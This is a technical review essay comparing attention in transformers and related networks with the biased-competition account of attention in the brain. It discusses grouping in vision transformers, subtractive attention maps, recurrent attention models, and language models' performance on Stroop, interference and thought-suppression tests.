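A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that its attention heads group similar-looking patches rather than select what matters for a task. In their account, a query matches a key well when the two patches have similar features, so each patch's vector moves towards those of similar patches. They compare each layer to one round of relaxation labelling, an older computer vision technique that repeatedly revises the interpretation of each part of an image to fit its neighbours.

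A head can also match patches that differ, because it computes queries and keys with different matrices. Suppose red patches have the vector (1, 0) and green patches have (0, 1). If the keys equal these vectors but the query matrix swaps the two numbers, red patches will attend more to green patches than to red ones. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that early layers in many of these models attend more to similar patches, but noted that attending to dissimilar patches can provide useful context.

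To measure grouping, Mehrani and Tsotsos made images with four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. For each channel of an attention layer's output, they compared the average values $A_1$ and $A_2$ at the two groups of shapes:

$$\text{grouping index} = \frac{|A_1-A_2|}{A_1+A_2}.$$

Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2. In one standard model, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The layers of the other models also had indices clearly above zero, with a few exceptions.

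This is weaker evidence for grouping than it seems. Even if every patch attended only to itself, a channel that responds to red would have different values at red and green shapes, so the index would be above zero. The index shows that the output distinguishes the groups, but not that attention between patches brought the members of each group together.

The other test used odd-one-out displays, in which one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size. Such an item attracts a person's attention almost at once. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the channels of each attention layer's output into a single map and checked the map's highest points in turn until they reached the odd item. In most models, the maps did no better than chance, although items that differed in colour were easier to find. In photographs, the map usually peaked higher at a distractor than at the odd object.

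An unusual item therefore gains no reliable advantage in these maps, which counts against a stimulus-driven bias. But averaging hundreds of channels could hide an item that stands out clearly in only a few of them. More of the odd items stood out in maps made after the layer added its output back to the residual stream. The models had also learned to classify images rather than to look for exceptions, and Mehrani and Tsotsos suggest retraining them on odd-one-out images.

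They argue, without testing this, that a vision transformer has no top-down selection because information runs only from the image to the output, so goals cannot affect it. This is true of a classifier that receives only an image, because it has no input that specifies the task. One-way processing is not the reason, since the 1999 model of biased competition is also feedforward, and a language model can receive its task in the prompt, before the text it has to process.

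Later evidence supports the positive half of their claim, since some vision transformers group objects much as people do. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots were on the same object, especially when the dots were close together.

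Adeli and colleagues then took each model's final vectors for the two patches under the dots and trained a small classifier to answer the same question. With DINOv3, a transformer trained on images without labels, the classifier was right on 91.9% of the students' trials. With the best transformer of the same type trained on labelled images, it was right on 72.2%. DINOv3 also gave the best predictions of how long people took. Across nine models, those predictions were better when patches from the same object had more similar vectors than patches from different objects. An earlier model, in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), used this kind of similarity to simulate attention spreading through an object.

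Such grouping does not require self-attention. A convolutional network, which has no attention heads, reached 86.7% accuracy after learning to imitate a DINOv3 transformer. The training seems to matter more than the heads. Adeli and colleagues took four networks that had been trained on labels and fine-tuned them to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches, which raised their accuracy by about 8 to 18 percentage points.

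Grouping is part of biased competition in the version by Duncan and colleagues, where units that respond to the same object support one another, which helps them win or lose together. The two-dot task tests this cooperation within an object but not the suppression between objects, because it doesn't make objects compete. It also gives the model no information about which object is relevant.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

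An ordinary head's shares are never negative, so with values of 60 and 10 its output always lies between the two. The Differential Transformer, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this restriction. Each head has two sets of queries and keys, computes a softmax from each, and subtracts one from the other:

$$A_{ij} = A^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda A^{(2)}_{ij}.$$

The network learns the gain $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose that the first softmax gives the two tokens shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The weights are then

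$$0.8 - 0.5\times0.3 = 0.65, \qquad 0.2 - 0.5\times0.7 = -0.15 .$$

The head now subtracts some of the second token's value. The weights sum to 0.5, so dividing them by 0.5 makes them comparable with ordinary shares. The rescaled weights are 1.3 and −0.3, which give an output of 75. No single softmax could produce that output from values of 60 and 10.

The purpose was to cancel noise, as Lygizou, Farsang and Grosu (2025) explain in *Differential Gated Self-Attention*. If an irrelevant token gets a share of 0.1 in both maps and $\lambda$ is close to one, the subtraction almost eliminates it. Lygizou and colleagues kept the two maps but replaced the fixed gain with a gate that depends on the token:

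$$A_{ij} = g_i A^{(+)}_{ij} - (1-g_i) A^{(-)}_{ij}.$$

Each head computes the gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token at position $i$. With the shares from the example, a gate of 0.9 gives weights of 0.69 and 0.11, so the head adds both tokens' values. A gate of 0.6 gives 0.36 and −0.16, so it subtracts the second token's value. The same head can therefore add a token's value at one position and subtract it at another.

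Lygizou and colleagues took the idea from lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours so that the stronger ones stand out. The gated head differs from this because its inhibitory map has its own queries and keys, so a token can receive a negative weight without any other token having a high positive one. A network could learn to make inhibition depend on a rival's strength, but the equation does not require it.

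The inhibitory shares create a different kind of dependence. If the second token's inhibitory share in the first example rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its weight falls to −0.25, while the first token's weight rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The first token gains because the inhibitory shares must also sum to one, which leaves less inhibition for it. As in ordinary attention, this follows from the softmax and would happen in an untrained network.

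The gated version improved accuracy mainly on one task, in which Lygizou and colleagues trained small models to sort messages into 20 newsgroups. The ordinary transformer reached 51.5%, the Differential Transformer between 46.4% and 50.0% depending on its size, and the gated version between 59.1% and 63.5%. On three easier text tasks, the gains over an ordinary transformer were at most about two percentage points. The largest gain on images was also about two points, on a set of small colour photographs.

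Simple subtraction did not help with the newsgroups, so the gate seems to matter. But these comparisons are between whole architectures, and the gated model also differed from the ordinary transformer in other ways, such as its feedforward layers. Measuring what inhibition contributes would require removing only the negative weights and keeping the rest of the design.

### Inhibition among word senses

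A more recent language model provides this kind of control. A Backpack language model represents each word by several fixed vectors, often corresponding to different meanings or uses. A transformer weights these sense vectors according to the context, and the model predicts the next token from their weighted sum. The weights normally come from a softmax, so the model can ignore a meaning of "bank" but cannot subtract it. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) replaced each softmax with the difference between two softmaxes.

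In their main model, which has about 70 million parameters, this lowered the perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 21.09, so subtraction closed 31% of the gap. Skianis and colleagues also trained versions that kept some features of the design but not others:

| How the model computes the sense weights | Perplexity | Share of the improvement |
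|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 24.60 | 0% |
| Two softmaxes, added | 24.30 | 28% |
| One softmax with a learned scale | 24.51 | 9% |
| Difference of two, with the gain fixed at zero | 24.55 | 5% |
| Negative weights from a different rule | 24.72 | −11% |
| Difference of two, with a learned gain | 23.52 | 100% |

Most of the improvement depends on negative weights, but negative weights alone are not enough, since a different way of producing them gave no improvement. Having a second map and freeing the weights from summing to one each account for little of the improvement.

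The learned gain rose from 0.5 to 0.85 during training and had not levelled off by the end. Skianis and colleagues also did shorter runs with starting gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which all ended between 0.66 and 0.75. How much the model subtracts therefore depends mostly on training. A higher gain need not produce negative weights, because subtraction only shrinks a weight that is larger in the first map than in the second. But in the trained model, negative weights made up 45% of the total absolute weight.

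For the word "bank" in a sentence about a river, these weights were 0.33 for the financial sense and −0.10 for the river sense. In a sentence about finance, they were 0.46 and −0.50. The ordinary Backpack could only raise the weight of the financial sense, from 0.09 to 0.36, and left that of the river sense almost unchanged at about 0.06.

Each sense has its own pair of softmaxes, which divide attention among the words in the text, not among the meanings of one word. A higher weight for the financial sense therefore cannot directly lower the weight of the river sense. Both weights respond to the context, so they can move in opposite directions without suppressing each other. This looks like competition between two meanings, with the context as the bias.

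The "bank" example is also not typical, because the model seems to use subtraction for many purposes besides choosing a word's meaning. Skianis and colleagues set the trained model's negative weights to zero and rescaled the rest. The average loss rose by 2.45 after words with one dictionary meaning and by 2.24 after words with eight or more. It rose even more after tokens such as punctuation and fragments of words. If inhibition mainly removed wrong meanings, the loss should have risen most after ambiguous words.

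Removing the negative weights from the trained model raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350, but a model trained without them from the start was only about one point worse than the original. The removal did far more damage because the rest of the trained network had adapted to the subtraction. Testing whether a design needs a component therefore requires retraining without it, since an ablation of this kind only shows that a particular trained network depends on it.

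As Skianis and colleagues had predicted, subtraction made almost no difference to an ordinary transformer, whose perplexity went from 21.09 to 21.00. Attention shares in a transformer are positive, but a head can still inhibit because its value and output matrices can contain negative numbers, which let it write the negative of a vector. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 does this when it attends to "love" and lowers that word's logit. In a Backpack, the sense vectors are fixed, so the context can turn addition into subtraction only through the weights.

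### Letting memory guide attention

Subtraction lets a network combine tokens in a new way, but it does not give the network a goal. In a typical attention experiment on monkeys, a cue marks one location and disappears, and the animal has to remember that location until the relevant stimulus appears. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (Morgan, Albanna and Herman, 2025) describes a small vision transformer built for such a task. The model's working memory lasts from one image to the next and feeds back into attention.

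Each trial had seven steps. The model saw a cue, then a blank screen, and then four striped patches, one in each corner. On half of the trials, one patch changed its orientation. At each step, the model could wait or report a change, and it received a reward only for correctly reporting a change or correctly waiting to the end. The form of the cue indicated how likely a change was to occur at the cued location, from 25% to 100%.

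Memory influences attention by multiplication. For image patches $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (q_i^{\text{image}} \odot q_i^{\text{memory}})\cdot(k_j^{\text{image}} \odot k_j^{\text{memory}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors. Memory can therefore make some features of the current image count more than others. A softmax turns the scores into shares, as in any other head.

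The trained model used the cue much as a monkey does. When the cue was fully reliable during training, the model detected about half of the 10-degree changes at the cued location but only about 15% at an uncued one. A cue that carried no information about the location had almost no effect. Attention went to the cue when it appeared and stayed there during the blank screen. It spread out when the striped patches appeared and returned to the cued location shortly before a change was due. Morgan and colleagues point out that attention often has no effect on the initial responses of neurons in monkeys either.

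A large change at an uncued location also drew attention away from the cued one, almost completely if the cue was uninformative and less so if it was reliable. Biased competition describes this kind of trade-off between task signals and salience. But the softmax forces the attention shares to sum to one, which partly explains the loss at the cued location, and the experiment does not show that the patches' representations weaken each other.

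Morgan and colleagues also overrode the attention shares. Shifting attention when the orientation changed altered how often and how quickly the model reported a change, but shifting it during the cue had little effect. They compare this with experiments that stimulate the monkey superior colliculus, where timing also matters. Shifting attention in the model changed both its ability to detect changes and its general tendency to report them, so intervening on a single component can affect both measures.

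They then varied the feedback and the training:

| Version | Training signal | Effect of the cue | Effect of overriding attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory multiplies the image signals | Reward | Strong | Strong |
| Memory adds to the image signals | Reward | Moderate | Moderate |
| Memory supplies extra tokens | Reward | Weak | Weak |
| Supervised | Whether a change occurred | None | Minimal |
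| Supervised | The correct actions | None | Minimal |

The form of the feedback clearly matters, but feedback produced the cueing effect only when combined with training by reward. The supervised versions also had memory and feedback, and they performed the task reasonably well without relying on the cue.

Every version in this comparison keeps at least some of the feedback, so the comparison can't show whether the cueing effect requires it. The cue disappears before the striped patches appear, so the model can use it only with some kind of memory. But memory also feeds into the part of the network that chooses an action, and this could make the model more likely to report changes at the cued location without altering attention. A more informative test would keep the connection from memory to action and retrain the model without the one from memory to attention.

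Morgan and colleagues suggest that the memory creates the kind of bottleneck biased competition requires, because the model cannot look back at earlier images. But the memory has four slots, one for each corner, so the four patches do not have to compete for a place. The competition for a limited total is in the attention shares, which the ordinary transformer also has.

### Turning features up and down from above

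Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, started from the visual system instead of the transformer. Their network has a feature pathway that runs from the image towards the answer, and an attention pathway that runs back down. It processes each input several times. On the first pass, attention treats all locations and features alike. On later passes, the attention pathway combines the task with what the network has already found, and multiplies the features in each layer by

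$$1 + 0.5a, \qquad -1 < a < 1 .$$

The gain therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If two equally strong features receive gains near opposite limits, one becomes almost three times as strong as the other. Several layers can each apply their own gain, so the difference may grow further. Salehi and colleagues also normalize the network's activity to approximate divisive normalization in the brain. Reynolds and Heeger's model has the same general arrangement of a gain followed by normalization, which is much closer to biased competition than a subtracted attention map is.

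A single network learned seven tasks with handwritten digits. The tasks included following a cue to a location, finding a digit that looked different from the others, tracking a moving digit, and searching for whichever digit the experimenters named. The search task requires top-down selection because the target can change while the image stays the same. Mehrani and Tsotsos found this kind of selection missing from vision transformers.

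Smaller networks with the same design reproduced several effects from experiments on people. To locate a striped patch half of the time, the network needed a contrast of 0.21 when a cue pointed to the right place and 0.25 when the cue pointed elsewhere. In another task, the network had to notice a change in a patch's orientation. The change it needed rose from 7.9 degrees when the patch was alone to 10.0 degrees with seven distractors. With a single distractor, a misleading cue raised the required change from 8.8 to 10.1 degrees.

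Noise could explain the effect of distractors more simply than competition for a limited resource, although the effect is consistent with both. Each patch was noisy, so every additional patch gave the network another chance to misclassify noise as a change. Even an observer with unlimited capacity would do worse as the number of noisy patches grew.

Salehi and colleagues also compared the network's units with neurons. In one task, a cue marked one of two curves, and the network had to follow that curve to its end. Units in the first layer responded more strongly to a curve when it was the target than when it was the distractor. The difference between the two responses divided by their sum had a median of 0.43, which means the response to the target was about 2.5 times as strong. In V1 of monkeys performing a similar task, the median was 0.27 on a related but different index, so the two figures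 are only roughly comparable. In a later layer, attention made units respond more strongly without changing which orientation they preferred, which matches earlier recordings from V4.

Some of these similarities are less surprising than others. Training on the curve task rewarded the network for producing an attention map that matched the target, and the design multiplies features by that map, so stronger responses to the target are almost what one would expect. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that attention scales a unit's responses without changing its preferences. The experiment shows that the design can learn to use a gain correctly, but it gives little independent evidence that the brain does so.

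The curve experiment also leaves out the most important case for biased competition, in which both stimuli are inside the receptive field. Salehi and colleagues selected units with one curve inside their receptive field and the other outside it, whereas Moran and Desimone found that attention affected V4 most when both stimuli were inside. An experimenter could test this case directly in the same network by putting a good and a poor stimulus in one unit's receptive field, measuring the response to each alone and to both, and checking whether attention moves the response to the pair towards the response to the attended stimulus alone. Repeating the test with the gain fixed at 1 would show whether any shift depends on feedback.

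The output of the network's first pass can partly substitute for a test without feedback, because attention has not yet had any effect. In photographs of celebrities, blonde hair often goes with the label "female". The first pass relied too much on hair, and after feedback the network attended more to the face and classified more people correctly. But training scored only the answer after feedback, so the first pass never learned to answer alone. Its errors therefore do not show that a network without feedback would make the same mistakes. As with the Backpack, a fair comparison requires retraining the network without feedback.

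Salehi and colleagues found that adding attention made a network learn to recognise objects in composite images faster and more robustly. This finding does not show whether the effects of cues and distractors would disappear without attention.

Feedback is clearly unnecessary for some effects. People easily link separate line segments into a smooth contour, and Doshi (2025) showed that purely feedforward networks can do this in a human-like way, although researchers have often attributed the ability to recurrent or lateral connections. After fine-tuning, such networks also showed uncrowding, in which adding more distractors makes a target easier to recognise. If networks with and without feedback can both match people's behaviour, their behaviour alone cannot show which is more like the brain. To find out, experimenters have to intervene on the brain's feedback. For example, they could block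 it after neurons first respond to a pair of stimuli and check whether the neurons still come to favour the relevant one.

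## Behaviour under distraction and conflict

Psychologists often study attention by giving people irrelevant information that is hard to ignore. Language models can take versions of many of these tests, and some of their errors resemble the ones people make. But as with the networks in the previous section, a model that behaves like people does not necessarily work the way they do.

### Naming the colour of a word

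In the Stroop task, a person sees words in coloured ink and must name the ink's colour. The word and the ink may match (BLUE in blue) or conflict (RED in blue), or the word may be unrelated to colour (TABLE). People usually respond most slowly when the two conflict, as *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict* explains. In data from 466 adults that *Pulse Focus* (2026) reanalysed, conflict slowed responses by an average of 114 milliseconds, but accuracy stayed above 95%. In terms of biased competition, the word is the stronger competitor, and the instruction biases the outcome towards the ink.

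Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026). Each image contained 1 to 40 words, according to Dolan's *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (2026), and the models had to either read the words or name their colours. When every word named a different colour from its ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly in five-word lists, 57% in ten-word lists and 15% in 40-word lists, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude's accuracy stayed at around 76% for lists of up to 20 words, then fell to 24% at 40 words, according to Digital Today.

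According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models still read the words almost perfectly and named colours well when word and ink matched. Success on matching words reveals little, because a model that reads the word instead of naming the ink colour also gets these right. Accuracy was also nearly perfect on a better control, a string of Xs in coloured ink, so the models could evidently identify the colours when no word competed with them.

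The decline is too steep to come only from slips accumulating over the list. If the model had a 3.1% chance of slipping into reading at each word and never recovered, it would score the observed 91% on five words, but 84% on ten and 56% on 40, far above GPT-4o's actual scores. A longer list must therefore make errors more likely at each word.

When a list mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero. A mixed list has fewer conflicts than an equally long list in which every word conflicts, so the number of conflicts alone can't explain the drop. The model's own earlier answers may contribute to the errors. After it correctly answers "red" for RED in red and "blue" for BLUE in blue, its output so far is the same as if it had been reading the words.

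Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack an explicit mechanism for top-down control. But an instruction can change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents as it reads, so some transformers have a top-down signal, even if it is too weak for this task. Patel also told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, which suggests the collapse is not a fixed limit of the architecture.

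The two main models date from 2024. The researchers found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which date from 2025 and are no longer the leading models. GPT-5 solved the task almost perfectly when it wrote and ran code. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair if the aim is to study attention, but matters less if it is to find out what an AI system can do.

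### Conflict without long lists or images

The failure also occurs with single words. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on single colour words. When word and ink conflicted, CLIP chose the caption with the right word 97.8% of the time but the one with the right ink only about 20% of the time. After the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense, about 78% of its choices matched the ink.

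CLIP processes the image separately from the caption, so the caption cannot change how it represents the image. Its image representations differed more between words than between ink colours. Moving a representation along a direction related to words reliably changed CLIP's choice, while moving it along one related to colours had much less effect. Many vision-language models use such an image encoder, so a word may dominate the image representation before the instruction can have any influence. This also weakens the control with strings of Xs, because a model that represents the colour of Xs well may still represent the colour of a real word poorly.

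The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B named the right ink colour on 60.0% of conflicting images when they asked only for the ink colour, but on 31.1% when they used a longer prompt and also told it to ignore the word. They suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it, although the two prompts differed in other ways. Across nine further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

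In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the ink with a written colour label, so the task needed no image. Conflict reduced the average accuracy of 54 open-weight models from 92.6% to 55.5%, compared with a drop from 97.6% to 92.5% in people who did the ordinary task. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of the conflicting trials, while people did so on 4.2%. The gap was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

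Misread images cannot explain these errors, but the text version also changes the conflict, because both the label and the distractor are now words and a habit of reading favours neither. Some models may simply have mixed up which word to report.

Results on the flanker task, in which people identify the middle item in a row and ignore its neighbours, depend just as much on the details of the test. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models were almost perfect on strings of identical letters but scored 40–60% on strings such as BBCBB, compared with about 93–96% for people. When Hou and colleagues used arrows and other symbols, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, and the difference was not statistically clear. Letter strings may be harder because one token can cover several letters, which makes the middle one difficult to find.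 Strings of identical letters would hide this problem, since any letter gives the right answer.

Models with similar architectures can also differ greatly in how much interference they show. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort items more slowly when the categories pair concepts they don't usually associate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed clear interference, while GPT-5 showed almost none. Both are transformers, so differences in training probably matter.

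None of these studies gave Patel's long lists to a leading model of 2026, but newer models show a related kind of interference. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many items a model could count while carrying out a second task. A task involving rules reduced the number from about 90 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 350 to 226 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Extra text of the same length had almost no effect, so the loss came from the task, not the longer prompt. People also do worse when they do two things at once, but this test does not make two answers compete, as the Stroop task does.

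### Old values that intrude on new ones

Suppose a text gives a door code as 41, then changes it to 77 and later to 23. A person asked for the current code might still answer 41 or 77. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which earlier learning disturbs memory of something learned later. They have studied it since at least the 1950s.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested language models on streams of updates in which each new value replaced the last. With few updates, the models were usually right, and when they occasionally erred, they tended to give a value from just before the final one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually included values that had never appeared.

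*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which later information disturbs memory of earlier information. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. People who learn pairs of items usually show the opposite pattern. Under proactive interference, the models tended to give one of the earliest values, whereas under retroactive interference they more often failed to retrieve the value at all.

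*Learning to Forget* (2026) interprets the errors as old values suppressing the current one, and argues that standard attention cannot inhibit selectively. The errors do not establish suppression, because every old value has the same label as the current one and can dilute the attention it receives without weakening its representation. A general preference for the start of a text would also produce errors from early values. Transformers can learn to inhibit particular tokens, as heads such as L10H7 in GPT-2 show, although those heads may not help with this task.

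Telling a model to ignore the earlier values helps only slightly, according to *Learning to Forget*. The model may fail to inhibit the old values, or it may not represent clearly which value came last, in which case the instruction would not help it separate the old values from the latest one.

### Instructions not to think of something

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, but the thought kept returning. When the researchers later allowed them to think of it, these people did so more often than people who had been free to think of it from the start.

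Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and either told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or said nothing about bears. Across 17 concepts, the model never used the words for a concept when told not to mention it, but used them in 10% of answers when the prompt did not include the concept.

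Ramnauth and Scassellati then used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. The probes gave the highest scores when the model had to mention the concept, lower scores when the prompt forbade it, and the lowest when the prompt left it out. The order was the same in two other models, tested with prompts that forbade the concept by describing it. A forbidden concept never consistently scored above a requested one, so the full human effect did not appear. The comparison also differs from Wegner's, in which the rebound came after the ban ended. A closer test would lift the ban partway through a conversation and count how often the model then brought up the bear.

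An instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear", so some trace of the concept is unavoidable. At the last token of the input, the concept was easiest to detect in the first few layers and faded in deeper ones, but it stayed strong when the model had to mention it. This looks more like successful suppression than an inability to suppress.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured attention to the words for the concept. On average, heads attended to them slightly less when the prompt forbade the concept than when it requested it, but some heads in the middle layers attended to them more. The largest increase was in head 4 of layer 14, whose attention to these words was 6.8 percentage points higher when the prompt forbade the concept.

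This head's extra attention might help the model obey, even though it resembles the white bear effect in people. The S-inhibition heads and L10H7 in GPT-2 also attend to the words they act against. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Removing the head would be a more informative test. If the model then mentioned the bear more often, the head was probably helping to suppress it.

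In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told nine Claude models released up to 2025 to write a particular sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely each model's activations matched a vector for that word. In every model, the match was stronger under "think about" than under "don't think about", but above the baseline under both.

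The instruction therefore shifts the representation in the direction expected of a top-down bias. But both instructions name the word, so part of the remaining activity may come from reading it. A control prompt that mentions aquariums without asking the model to do anything with them would show how much. Some of the activity may also help the model avoid the concept, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse at avoiding "France" when researchers removed its early representation of the country. Both studies test top-down bias, but neither tests competition because neither gave the forbidden concept a rival.

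### Telling the explanations apart

Even in people, response times and error rates are poor evidence of what causes Stroop interference, as *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* points out. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* argues that differences between people, which researchers often attribute to executive control, also reflect how fast people process words and colours and how strongly stimuli inhibit each other.

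The same problem arises when a model's colour naming gets worse as a list grows. At least four causes could produce the same curve, but each should look different inside the model:

| Cause | What should change as the list grows |
|---|---|
| Dilution of attention | The model represents each ink colour correctly, but the heads that retrieve it give it a smaller share of their attention |
| Misread image | The image representation loses the ink colour or attaches it to the wrong word, whatever the instruction |
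| Training habit | The word's logit rises relative to the colour's under both instructions, to name colours and to read |
| Failed inhibition | The instruction to name colours lowers the word's logit less and less, compared with the instruction to read |

The most useful measurement would therefore use the same image with both instructions. At each word, a researcher would record how well the model represents the ink, how much attention the ink receives, and the logits of the ink colour and the word. Several of these causes may operate together, so the researcher would then have to change each quantity and measure how much accuracy recovers.

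A Stroop-like test without images shows why the logits have to be separate. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used prompts that redefine a familiar word, for example "doctor" as "forest", and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning favours "hospital". A control prompt redefines a more neutral word as "forest", with the same two candidates. In one example, Gemma-2-2B's log probability for "forest" exceeded that for "hospital" by 16.8 with the neutral word but by only 8.0 with "doctor". On average, the margin was smaller with the familiar word in all 11 models.

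Wang then patched activations from the control prompts into prompts that redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" as "big". Patching the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question word together restored between 92% and 106% of the lost preference in five small models. When the activation for the new meaning came from an unrelated example, the logit of the familiar answer still fell, but the logit of the right answer fell much more, so weakening the familiar answer was not enough to restore the preference. This result does not rule out mutual suppression, because the unrelated activation also removed information needed to produce the right answer.

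*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) is the closest internal test of the Stroop task. People usually handle a word that conflicts with its colour better if the previous word also conflicted, and 12 of 13 models showed the same pattern on two-word lists. The exception already named every colour correctly, so it had little room to improve. In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features that were more active after a conflict. Setting them to zero raised errors on a conflicting second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its colour, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word conflicted.

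Removing these features barely affected accuracy on words that matched their ink, but this isn't enough to show that the features specifically resolve conflict. A model that had lost the ability to name colours could still get those words right by reading them. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes repeated the word "ink". Running the same ablation on coloured Xs would help, because reading an X doesn't give its colour. If errors rose there too, that would suggest the features support colour naming in general.

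To test whether the word and the ink colour suppress each other, researchers have to strengthen each one's representation separately and check whether the other's logit falls. If only the instruction changes the two logits, the model has a top-down bias but no mutual suppression.
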